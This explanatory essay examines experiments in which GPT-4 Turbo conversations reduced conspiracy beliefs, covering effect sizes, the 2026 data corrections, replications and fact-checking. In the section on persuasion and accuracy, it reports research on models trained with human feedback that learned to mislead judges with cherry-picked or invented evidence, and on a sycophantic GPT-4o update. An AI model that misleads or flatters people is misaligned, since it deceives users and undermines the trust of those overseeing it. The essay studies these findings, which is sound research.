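# Accurate persuasion in AI conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs

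## Conspiracy beliefs, persuasion and what accuracy means

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory had a short conversation about it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model argued against the theory, and on average people came away believing it less. Many psychologists had thought that argument could do little to weaken conspiracy beliefs. A fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and rated nearly all of them true. A speaker who is willing to say anything has more arguments to choose from than one who sticks to the truth, so it is not obvious that an effective persuader would also be accurate. The experiments bear on whether, and under what conditions, AI can be highly persuasive without becoming less accurate.

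### What a conspiracy theory is

Scholars disagree about the definition of a conspiracy theory, mainly over whether it should imply that the theory is dubious. The psychologists Douglas and Sutton (2023), in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, define a conspiracy theory as a belief that at least two people or groups have secretly worked together towards some end, in a matter that concerns the public and that the public does not know about. This definition includes the belief that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, but excludes the belief that Al-Qaeda planned them, because the public generally accepts it. The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009), in *Conspiracy Theories*, require only that the theory explain an event by the hidden scheming of powerful people, and they call the Al-Qaeda account a true and justified conspiracy theory. The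 philosopher Cassam (2023), in *Conspiracy Theories*, prefers a critical definition, on which such theories are also speculative, contrary to received wisdom and closed to counterevidence, and so unlikely to be true.

Definitions of conspiracy theories describe them as unlikely at most, and some conspiracies have been real. Republican officials acting for the White House bugged the Democrats' offices at the Watergate. In the 1950s, the CIA gave people LSD under a project called MKULTRA to find out whether mind control was possible. Senior US officials also proposed Operation Northwoods, a plan to stage acts of terrorism and blame them on Cuba, though it was never carried out.

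Douglas and Sutton call conspiracy theories as a class "epistemically risky". Secret plots leave less evidence than open ones, and every extra conspirator and every extra year adds another chance for the secret to come out. If each conspirator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting the secret slip in any given year, the probability that a plot stays hidden for fifty years is about 95% with ten people and under 1% with a thousand. So before anyone examines the specific evidence, a theory that a handful of officials carried out a burglary is much more plausible than a theory that the moon landing was faked, which would require many more people to keep the secret.

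Participants in the AI experiments named the theory themselves, so lowering their belief in it makes their views more accurate only to the extent that the theory is false.

### Why psychologists expected facts to fail

One reason conspiracy beliefs are hard to change is motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, proposed that people who want to reach a certain conclusion search their memories and weigh evidence in the ways most likely to support it. They then look for flaws in any counterevidence. But Kunda also proposed that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct reasons for it that seem reasonable. An argument that takes those reasons away might therefore persuade even someone who doesn't want to change their mind.

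Another approach explains conspiracy beliefs by what they do for the believer. In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) sort the motives into epistemic ones (understanding what is going on), existential ones (feeling safe and in control) and social ones (thinking well of oneself and one's group). They report experiments in which belief in conspiracy theories rose when people felt unable to control outcomes and fell when experimenters affirmed their sense of control. If someone believes a conspiracy theory about the Twin Towers because the world feels out of control, explaining how heat weakens steel doesn't seem to address the reason for the belief.

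A belief that begins in anxiety can still depend on a factual claim about steel, and evidence about who comes to believe a theory does not establish what would make them stop believing it. Douglas and colleagues also found little sign that conspiracy theories satisfy the needs that draw people to them. Exposure to such theories seems to leave people feeling less in control.

Group loyalty also shapes conspiracy beliefs. Douglas and Sutton note that Democrats and Republicans in the United States each tend to suspect the other party of electoral fraud. Some scholars treat conspiracy beliefs as signals of group membership rather than attempts to get at the truth. If they are right, giving up a belief would harm a person's ties to the group, and factual evidence would not make up for that loss.

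Sunstein and Vermeule call the structure of conspiracy theories self-sealing. Cassam explains that believers can take a lack of evidence for the plot as a sign that the plotters covered their tracks, and can assume the plotters planted any evidence against it. Believers may also see the debunker as an agent or dupe of the conspiracy. In an earlier version of their article, also titled *Conspiracy Theories*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2008) warned that believers may take attempts to dispel a theory as further proof of it. They concluded that the obvious remedy, credible public information, does not work in any straightforward way.

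Yet they also hold that most believers are neither ill nor simply irrational, but suffer from a "crippled epistemology", meaning they have very few relevant sources of information. They proposed that governments infiltrate extremist groups to introduce other information. This proposal only makes sense if believers can respond to information from someone they have not already dismissed.

### How well earlier attempts worked

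Random assignment means chance decides which participants get the treatment, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. A control group does not get the treatment, and its scores show what would have happened without it. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Standardised effect sizes let researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires.

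The control group is especially important in this field because researchers often pick participants who express a strong belief. People who score unusually high once tend to score a bit lower the next time, even if nothing has persuaded them. Without a control group, this effect, called regression to the mean, looks just like successful persuasion.

Just before the AI experiments, the evidence on reducing conspiracy beliefs was discouraging. In *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and judged most of the interventions ineffective. Their university, University College Cork, said in its announcement, *Most existing methods to tackle conspiracy beliefs are ineffective, study finds* (2023), that traditional fact-based counterarguments "don't work" and that methods that foster critical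 thinking are more promising.

A larger and more recent meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, is somewhat more favorable to using facts. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Lukasz Stasielowicz, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples with 27,996 participants. The average effect was small, at 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval from 0.12 to 0.20. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be four points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated participant would hold a weaker conspiracy belief than a randomly chosen control participant about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the interventions had no effect.

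Effects varied widely around the average. Stasielowicz told Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, that some interventions barely changed beliefs or seemed to strengthen them. Fact-checking a theory's particular claims tended to work better than teaching general scepticism, which is close to the opposite of the Cork verdict. Studies that combined several good practices, such as fact-checking, tailoring the content to a specific belief and measuring belief with more than one question, could find effects above 0.3, though asking more questions improves the measurement rather than the intervention. All these numbers warrant caution. Stasielowicz rated 82% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because participants can easily guess a study's purpose. Few studies checked whether the change lasted.

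The effects from 2024 are much larger. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up to those experiments, puts them at 0.79 and 1.15. These figures are not fully comparable with 0.16. The AI experiments measured the specific belief that the AI had argued about, and they kept only people who rated that belief at 50 or more on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), hereafter the Belief scale. Stasielowicz found larger effects when the measure closely matched the argument, and slightly larger effects when people started with stronger beliefs. But the AI experiments also relied on a single question, which tends to go with smaller effects. These differences are unlikely to account for a gap of five to seven times.

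### Why persuasion might cost accuracy

Suppose someone has a large stock of possible messages and picks whichever changes the most minds. Write P(m) for how far a message m moves its audience, M for the whole stock, and T for the accurate messages within it. Because T is a part of M,

max P(m) over M ≥ max P(m) over T.

A truth constraint, meaning an instruction to persuade using only accurate statements, therefore can never increase the maximum persuasion possible. The maximum stays the same if at least one of the most persuasive available messages is accurate. Otherwise, there is a persuasion–accuracy trade-off, and reaching the maximum requires saying something inaccurate.

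The inequality does not establish how often accuracy makes a message less persuasive. A liar can invent a document that would settle the matter, while an honest speaker can use only documents that exist. But listeners can ask where the document came from, and somebody arguing for a true conclusion has plenty of evidence that is already consistent. The inequality also concerns the best message available, which real persuaders do not find. A clumsy persuader might even do better under a truth constraint, if it steers them towards good arguments. The risk from falsehoods grows with the power of the search. A writer who tries three drafts will rarely find a falsehood more persuasive than any accurate message, but a training process that tries millions will probably find one if it exists.

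The same worry applies to ordinary chatbots, which developers don't build to change minds. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the chatbot is adjusted to give answers that score well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, pointed out that this process rewards answers for looking right to a person with limited time. They linked the danger to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes the target.

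Wen and colleagues then tested this with a small language model that read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Human judges had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained the model against two automatic scorers. The judges' approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with one and 9.4 with the other, but the model's answers became hardly any more correct. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one scorer and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. In a programming task, where the training reward depended on passing two simple tests, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness.

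These were small models, and the judges had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, so the gap between looking right and being right was already wide. Careful judges with plenty of time would presumably narrow it. But someone chatting with an AI about the moon landings is more like the hurried judges.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it sycophantic, too eager to please and agree. According to the company's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case is at best suggestive about the effect of the ratings. Hackenburg and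 colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they found that rewarding chat models for persuasiveness made them more persuasive and somewhat less accurate.

### What "accurate" can mean

So far, "accurate" has had three meanings, which usually but not always go together. It can mean that each factual statement is true (claim accuracy), that the statements together give a fair impression of the evidence, or that the listener ends up with a truer belief.

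In an invented case, Rosa believes, at 80 on the Belief scale, that the paint factory in her town knew for years that solvent was leaking into the wells and hid it. An AI tells her that the county tested the wells in 2015 and found nothing above the legal limits it checked, that the factory has passed every inspection since, and that local farms also let chemicals into the groundwater. All of this is true, and Rosa's belief drops to 35. But the AI does not mention that the 2015 test did not cover the solvent, or that the inspectors only ever looked at the chimneys.

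The AI's claim accuracy is perfect, but it gave Rosa the false impression that somebody looked for the solvent and failed to find it. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. Whether her belief became more accurate depends on whether the factory hid a leak, which the conversation did not establish. If it did, she has moved 45 points away from the truth, and if it didn't, she has moved 45 points towards it because of a bad argument. If the AI had instead explained exactly what the test and the inspections covered but got the year of the test wrong, a fact-checker would have marked a claim as false, even though Rosa would have had a fair picture of the evidence.

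Claim accuracy is the easiest of these to measure because a checker can take the statements one at a time. The fact-checker in 2024 and Hackenburg and colleagues both assessed this kind of accuracy. Judging the overall impression requires knowing what the AI left out. Judging whether a belief became truer requires knowing the truth. For an unsettled theory, the best belief rating may be something like 30, in which case an AI that argues a listener down to 0 has lowered the rating too far.

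Would GPT-4 have persuaded people more in these experiments if it had made false or misleading statements? If not, one possible reason is that most of the theories people named were false, so the strongest case against them was also the true one. Another is that the experimenters only instructed GPT-4 to persuade and didn't train it to, so nothing had yet selected for convincing falsehoods. If the first explanation is right, an AI should be less persuasive when it argues for a conspiracy theory than when it argues against one. If the second is right, accuracy should start to fall once someone trains a model by rewarding it for changing people's minds.

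## The debunking conversation and how much it changed belief

People who believe a conspiracy theory often know a great deal about it, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A leaflet about the moon landings therefore won't address what convinced many of its readers. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier debunking had failed for this reason. They expected a language model to do better because it can respond to each person's own evidence on almost any subject.

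They ran two experiments with Americans from Connect, an online service that pays people to take surveys. Study 1 took place in January 2024, and Study 2 took place in two waves in February and March. *Science* published the results that September. In 2026 the authors reported errors in their dataset and posted corrected files, which contain 748 participants for Study 1 and 1,346 for Study 2. The effect sizes in the 2024 article predate the correction, but the authors say the corrected ones have the same direction and about the same size.

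### From a theory to a rating

In Study 1, participants began by rating 15 well-known conspiracy theories. The researchers then asked them to describe a theory they found credible and, on the next page, the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. Rating the list first might have influenced some of the answers, so the researchers dropped that step from Study 2. They also disabled pasting to stop participants from using a chatbot to write their answers.

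The answers varied widely in how much reasoning they gave the AI to respond to. One participant wrote that radiation around the Earth would have killed any astronauts on the way to the moon, and that no other country has managed a landing, even though China could afford one. Another thought the royal family had Princess Diana killed, and said the plot was feasible because few people needed to know about it. A third, who thought powerful people had silenced the financier Jeffrey Epstein, conceded there was no evidence and said the idea just made sense.

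GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest version of GPT-4, summarised each answer in one sentence. The researchers told it to leave out the supporting evidence and any judgement, and to use wording that the believer would accept. Participants then rated that sentence on the Belief scale. The theory it states is the focal belief, the one the participant goes on to discuss. The researchers planned to analyse only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory, agreed that the summary was accurate and rated it at 50 or more. These filters use answers from before the conversation, so applying them can't by itself make the debunking look effective.

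The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of participants to the debunking conversation and the rest to a control conversation. In the control conversation, the AI asked people about the American medical system or firefighters, or argued with them over whether cats or dogs are better. Results did not differ significantly among the three topics, so the researchers pooled them. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

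For the debunking, GPT-4 Turbo received the one-sentence theory, the participant's rating of it and the participant's written reasons. The software entered the reasons as the opening message of the chat, so the AI's first message replied to that person's evidence. Three rounds followed. The AI's messages often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, and it wrote them without searching the web. The exchange took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

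### The instruction to persuade

The researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory. In the rest of the short prompt, they asked for a response that would persuade the person that the theory "is not supported, based on their own reasoning", a conversation in which people could reflect on and change their beliefs, and simple language.

The researchers' prompt did not mention accuracy or instruct the AI to make only true claims or provide evidence or sources. A fact-checker still rated nearly all of a sample of the AI's claims true. That accuracy may have come from how OpenAI had trained the model, or from the fact that most of the theories were false.

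The prompt also made no exception for true theories. If someone had named the CIA's MKULTRA experiments, the AI would have had the same instruction to talk them out of that belief.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, published one such conversation from DebunkBot, a public website that the researchers set up using the same method and almost the same prompt. Dollman brought up the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory and pointed to how close the Wuhan Institute of Virology is to the first outbreak. The AI began by welcoming Dollman's openness to other perspectives and agreeing that it was natural to question the coincidence. When Dollman turned to distrust of large organisations and bias among scientists, the AI called these important points, and in its next message it said it appreciated Dollman's candour. Dollman felt that they were getting nowhere and asked for the one piece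 of evidence most damaging to the theory, and the AI's reply was the most convincing it had given.

Dollman concluded that the AI was probably too reactive, because it let the believer choose what to argue about. This criticism is awkward for the researchers, who thought the method would work because it answered the believer's own evidence. But this was only one person's conversation, and the topic was hard for the method. Whether the virus came from a laboratory is still an open question, so an instruction to argue that the belief is unsupported assumes more than the same instruction would for the belief that the moon landing was faked.

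### Working out the effect

Some of the fall in belief after debunking may be regression to the mean, and the control group's change estimates how much. The effect of the treatment is therefore

(debunking group's fall) − (control group's fall).

Costello and colleagues reported each Study 1 group's average starting belief and the percentage by which it fell, which is enough to do the calculation.

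| Study 1 | Before | Fall in % | Fall in points | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking | 83.55 | 21.43 | 17.90 | 65.65 |
| Control conversation | 84.06 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 83.19 |

The difference is 17.90 − 0.87, or about 17.0 points.

The published effect is 16.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 13.8 to 19.7. It comes from a regression, which fits an equation of this form to everyone's ratings:

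belief after = a + b × debunked + c × belief before,

where "debunked" is 1 for people in the debunking group and 0 for the rest. The number b is the treatment effect, here −16.8. Including each person's starting belief corrects for the half-point by which the groups happened to differ at the outset. It also makes the estimate more precise, since much of the variation in final ratings is just variation in where people started. The small gap between 17.0 and 16.8 is nothing to worry about, as the published averages and percentages may not cover exactly the same people as the regression.

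The effect was smaller in Study 2, at 12.3 points, with an interval from about 10 to 15. Belief fell by 19.4% in the debunking group and 2.9% in the control group.

The headline figure of about 20% is a fall relative to starting belief, which was above 80 for most people. The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds* notes that average belief after the conversation was still above 60, so the typical participant still believed the theory, but less confidently. In Study 1, 27.4% of participants ended below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% after the control conversation. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), a press release from Rand's university, says about one in four participants disavowed their theory. That is too strong, because someone who went from 60 to 45 would be included.

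The standardised effect sizes, 1.15 and 0.79, slightly overstate the effect. The researchers divided the effect by the spread of starting beliefs after excluding everyone below 50, which made the spread smaller. In Study 1 it was about 15 points. If it were 25 points, the same effects would be 0.67 and 0.49. Those are still three to four times the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found across other interventions, so the exclusion explains less than half of the gap.

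Belief also fell on a measure that didn't use the AI's one-sentence summaries. In Study 1, 303 participants had a focal belief that closely matched one of the 15 listed theories, which they had rated before being asked to explain their belief. Debunking lowered their rating of the listed theory by 12 points.

### Who changed, and what else changed

The effect hardly depended on the subject of the theory. Belief fell significantly for 11 of the 12 types of theory that came up often enough to analyse. The most common theories concerned the assassination of John F. Kennedy, aliens and Covid-19. Even for fraud in the 2020 presidential election, a highly partisan theory, the effect was 10.6 points.

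The effect depended more on how much the theory mattered to people. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4). With a second statistical method, the typical effect in this group was nearer 10 points. By either estimate, debunking seems to work on committed believers, but less well than on others. Belief still fell by about 9 points among the top tenth of participants in general conspiracy-mindedness, who endorsed nearly everything on the list. It also fell more among people who trusted AI or institutions more, though even those with minimal trust in AI showed a drop of around 10 points.

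The results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the theory that people hold conspiracy beliefs because they meet psychological needs, which predicts that these believers would be almost impossible to persuade. The results fit a weaker version, which Costello and colleagues allow for, in which those needs make persuasion harder but don't prevent it.

The debunking also affected theories that the AI never discussed. In Study 1, average belief in the listed theories, excluding any that matched the focal belief, fell by 3.1 points after debunking and rose by 1.6 after the control conversation. Participants had never believed most of these theories, so their ratings had little room to fall. For theories they had initially rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points after debunking and 3.3 after the control conversation. Nobody had argued with the control group about conspiracies,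 so its drop reflects the regression to the mean that occurs when researchers select high ratings. Subtracting the control group's drop leaves an effect of about 6 points.

The reason for this is less clear. People may have noticed that an argument against one theory also applies to others, or become warier of such theories in general. They may also have wanted to seem consistent after becoming less sure of the theory they cared about.

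In Study 2, participants said after debunking that they were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory (by 0.39 standard deviations) and to ignore or argue with people who believe it (by 0.42). They were slightly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, but the difference was not statistically significant, and few had wanted to protest in the first place.

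These are all intentions. To measure something closer to behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and invited the participant to sign it. Many of the petitions supported the theory instead. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens. When crowd workers rated 404 of the petitions, a majority of raters judged only 199 to oppose the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure. This failure is strange, since the model had just argued effectively against the same theories, and it means the experiments have no evidence about what people did afterwards.

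### True conspiracies

In Study 2, 1.2% of participants named something that really happened, such as MKULTRA or the Gulf of Tonkin incident. After the debunking conversation, their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group. Rand considered this result important, saying in The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) that the effect "wasn't like mind control" and that the AI was "essentially following facts".

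The sample is too small to support that conclusion alone. In a study of this size, 1.2% is fewer than 20 people, split between two groups. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the AI could have greatly weakened true beliefs. Costello and colleagues also report that the effect differed significantly from that on everyone else, by about 21 points, but this comparison depends on the same few people.

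The pattern across all the theories is better evidence. GPT-4 Turbo rated how plausible each one was. For the least plausible 30%, debunking lowered belief by 16.3 points. For theories one step less plausible than the true conspiracies, a mixture of true statements and harmless ones, the estimated fall was 5.5 points, which chance could explain. The more the facts favoured the participants, the less the AI seemed to lower their belief, even though its instructions were the same.

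This evidence has two limitations. The researchers did not assign theories at random, so people who name plausible theories may be harder to persuade for some other reason. And the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, both rated the theories' plausibility and argued against them. If it wrongly rated a theory as implausible, it might also have argued against it more forcefully, which would produce the same pattern whether or not the theory was true.

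### The errors in the data

In February 2026 the article won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the publisher of *Science* awards. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors told the journal in May about problems with the dataset. *Science* responded in June with an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the journal looks into it. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists the notice among the events of the week ending 13 June.

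Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors learned some values in the article were difficult to reproduce from the public data. They investigated and found that their analysis code had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. They redid the analysis from the raw data, gave the corrected version to *Science*, and said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

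On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) replaced their earlier correction files in *Data from*, the article's public data archive, with a final set.

| | First reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 after screening | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 after screening | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Total in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Fall in belief | about 20% | about 20% |

The corrected total includes only people who gave a rating both before and after the conversation, so it is 50 lower than the sum of the two studies' totals.

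The original participant counts were inconsistent. The two studies total 2,327 people, well above the 2,190 in the abstract, and the numbers of men, women and others in Study 2 sum to 1,407 rather than 1,553. The larger Study 2 figure probably includes people whom the stated rules should have removed. According to the article, the researchers excluded anyone who found the AI's summary inaccurate, which was 9.4% of people in Study 2, and removing 9.4% from 1,553 leaves 1,407. These exclusions can't fully explain the error, because the corrected number is lower still. The new files also show which attempt the researchers kept when someone entered more than once.

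The correction also changed or clarified some choices about the analysis. The article described a regression with robust standard errors, a way of calculating uncertainty that allows some people's ratings to be more scattered than others'. The original code used ordinary standard errors for the headline results, and the correction does the same. The choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimates. For protest intentions, the correction uses only the second wave of Study 2, because the question in the first wave did not make clear whether the protest was for or against the theory.

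The revised abstract repeats every main finding. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop persisted after two months. The drop occurred across a range of theories, even when beliefs were strongly held. Belief in other theories also fell, and participants' intentions changed. The authors put the full list of corrected values and the code in a companion package.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that *Science* had published the correction. The archive mentions corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, which look like preparation for one, but it cites only the original article. Costello told Retraction Watch in June that no finding or conclusion would change.

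That seems likely to be right. Suppose the new total is the old one minus 146 people, and those people had responded twice as strongly as average. Removing them would lower the average effect by about 7%, or one point on the Belief scale. An error would have to be much worse than this to cast doubt on a result of 12 to 17 points. The episode does weaken confidence in the finer findings, such as the one about true conspiracies, where moving a few people between categories could change the answer.

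### Results from other data

New experiments are the better test of whether the effect is real, because errors in one dataset can't explain results from another. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments there. Retraction Watch reports no sample sizes or effects, so it is unclear how closely the results matched. But Nyhan was not one of the original authors, and he did not defend the journal, saying that the case shows why journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting a paper.

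Members of the original team have also replicated the effect. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers wrote down their plans before collecting the data, with 1,224 American adults. Conversations with another company's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, substantially lowered belief compared with two control conditions. So the result doesn't depend on the faulty dataset or on GPT-4.

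Dollman analysed data that Costello had shared from visitors to the DebunkBot website. Of those who finished a conversation and let researchers use their answers, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The analysis did not check the 2024 data, though it is sometimes taken to have done so, perhaps because its subtitle calls it a replication.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The website had no control group. Its visitors were mostly Democrats, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Some were clearly playing around, and others began at 0, so their belief could not fall. The site also invites people to test their beliefs against an AI, which Dollman thinks frames changing one's mind as losing. Still, a majority moved in the expected direction without being paid. The 17% who moved the other way show that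 an average fall of 20% can include people whose belief rose, although without a control group it is impossible to know how many of them would have drifted upwards anyway.

### Objections

Participants may have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. After eight minutes of hearing that a theory was false, they saw the same rating scale again and could guess which answer the researchers wanted. The control group didn't face this pressure, so subtracting its change does not correct for it.

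Costello and colleagues cite how long the change lasted and how far it spread as signs that people had really taken in the arguments. A change made out of politeness ought to fade within two months. This is some evidence against politeness, but the same researchers asked the same question at the follow-up, and people who remembered giving a lower rating might have repeated it. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Dialogues on Democracy*, which studied Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election, or made similar claims about it. Some of them received only a simple statement that their theory was incorrect, which was enough to show them the researchers' opinion. Conversations with the AI lowered belief by more. A long conversation may create more pressure to agree than a single sentence does, so politeness could still explain some of the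 result, though it would be surprising if it explained most of it.

Another objection is that the participants may be more patient with long text than most believers. People on Connect take surveys for money, and those in the 2024 experiments had also passed a test of whether they could write coherently. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure on Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents are less practised and much less attentive. Only 211 of the 901 people who entered passed the attention checks, and 101 had a conspiracy belief that qualified. Their average belief fell by 11 points, from 88. This small study had no control group, but belief fell by only one to three points in the control groups of the main experiments, so regression to the mean probably explains little of the drop.

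Hopkins and colleagues also recruited from Lucid, this time with a control conversation and 1,802 participants across two experiments. Belief fell again, and it fell most among the people who had been most certain of the fraud. This partly answers the objection that the method only works on easy cases, but the result does not cover people who would never agree to the conversation. Costello and colleagues accept that many committed believers will not choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and that nobody had tested the method on people who are active in conspiracy groups. Most visitors to DebunkBot left without finishing, though presumably most of them were only curious. The experiments estimate the conversation's effect on believers who complete it, but provide little evidence about how many would do so.

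Few people quit the studies (1.8% in Study 1 and 3.7% in Study 2), and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. This matters because if believers who found the AI irritating had quit halfway, the debunking group would have been left with its more persuadable members, and the method would have looked better than it was.

More participants were missing from the follow-ups, which the researchers carried out only for Study 1. About 16% of each group did not return after 10 days, and about 32% of the debunking group and 31% of the control group did not return after two months. The people who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed, but their belief may have risen again after the conversation. The researchers recalculated the effect on the assumption that the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned fully to their starting belief, and still found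 an effect of 12.7 points. That 14% is closer to the share missing at 10 days than at two months. Applying the same assumption to the third of participants missing at two months would reduce an effect of 17 points to about 11.5, which is still large by the standards of this field.

Whether two months justifies the word "durably" depends partly on what it is compared with, and few earlier studies of conspiracy beliefs did any follow-up. Among participants who came back after two months, average belief was within a tenth of a point of where it had been straight after the conversation, which is remarkable for an eight-minute exchange. But the confidence interval includes a rebound of up to 2.3 points. If the effect were fading at that rate, and kept shrinking by the same proportion every month, half of it would be gone after about nine months. If the best estimate is right, it would barely fade.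 Two months of data aren't enough to tell which is happening. The researchers also didn't track what participants read or watched in the meantime, and someone who returns every day to the forum where they first met the theory will hear arguments for it far more often than they heard the AI's arguments against it.

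## How the accuracy of the AI's claims was checked

In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its arguments without web search or instructions to be accurate. Costello and colleagues could not vet the messages before participants read them, so they hired a professional fact-checker to check a sample afterwards.

### The 2024 fact-check

The researchers used software to group the participants' theories by meaning, which produced 11 major groups, such as theories about the Kennedy assassination. For the fact-check, they chose example conversations from each group that they described as representative. The fact-checker rated all 128 claims GPT-4 Turbo made in these conversations, judging 127 (99.2%) true, one (0.8%) misleading and none false. The fact-checker also looked for political slant and found none.

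Costello and colleagues don't say how many conversations the check covered or how they chose them. The total is about 12 claims per group of theories. A later study found roughly that many checkable claims in a single conversation, so they probably took one conversation from each group. About 29% of the theories fitted no group, and a sample drawn from the groups would have left them out.

The data errors the authors reported in 2026 did not concern the text of the AI's messages. The notice that Phelan summarised does not mention the fact-check, and there is no obvious reason to revise the fact-check's result.

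### What 128 claims can establish

A sample with no false claims doesn't show that the AI never made any. If each claim has probability p of being false, independently of the others, the probability that n claims include no false ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 128 claims, the bound is 2.3%. One of the 128 was found to be false or misleading, and a similar calculation for those two categories together gives a bound of about 3.7%.

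Even an error rate as low as 2.3% would put a false claim in about one conversation in four, because each participant read about a dozen claims. Roughly 1,250 people had a debunking conversation, so the AI probably made around 15,000 claims. With 2.3% as the upper bound, up to about 350 of them could be false.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because the formula holds only if the claims are a random sample and errors are independent. A model that gets one detail of an event wrong will probably get others wrong too, so 128 claims from 11 conversations provide less information than 128 claims from 128 conversations. If the researchers chose examples that read well, they may also have chosen unusually accurate ones. Only one fact-checker checked the claims, so we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed.

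Costello and colleagues also cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated, or made up, 2.5% of its claims when summarising text it was given. Recalling the details of a 1963 murder investigation from memory is a different task, and probably harder to do accurately.

### Scoring claims automatically

Checking 128 claims is manageable for one person, but checking every claim in thousands of conversations is not. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, automated the job. Their participants each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it (bunking) or against it (debunking). The scoring works as follows:

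1. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, lists the specific factual claims in each of the AI's messages. It leaves out opinions, advice and rhetoric.
2. The same model sorts these claims into six categories, and the researchers keep only the one for claims concrete enough to verify. The other five cover vague generalities, inferences, political value judgements, truisms and statements about what people know or can know.
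3. The model marks whether each claim supports or opposes the participant's focal belief. Only claims on the side the AI was arguing for count towards the result.
4. Sonar Pro, a model from the company Perplexity that can search the web, scores each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true).
5. The researchers average the scores within each conversation. They also report the share of claims that scored below 40, which they count as false.

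Suppose an AI writes that it is natural to wonder about the Apollo photographs, that they show no stars because the astronauts set their cameras for bright sunlight, that the missions brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, and that the landings therefore certainly happened. Only the second and third statements would get an accuracy score, because the first is a courtesy and the last is an inference.

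In the first three experiments, the researchers scored 95,707 claims, about 35 per conversation. Only 12 or 13 per conversation were concrete claims that were relevant to the focal belief. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, so they could have made some choices about how to do it after seeing the data.

The accuracy check depends on how reliably Sonar Pro scores claims. Costello and colleagues describe its agreement with professional fact-checkers as high, but they give no figure and rely on an earlier study of conversations about elections. They are more specific about their other automated measures, reporting, for example, that the model that judged whether the AI had tried to persuade at all agreed with human coders 84% of the time.

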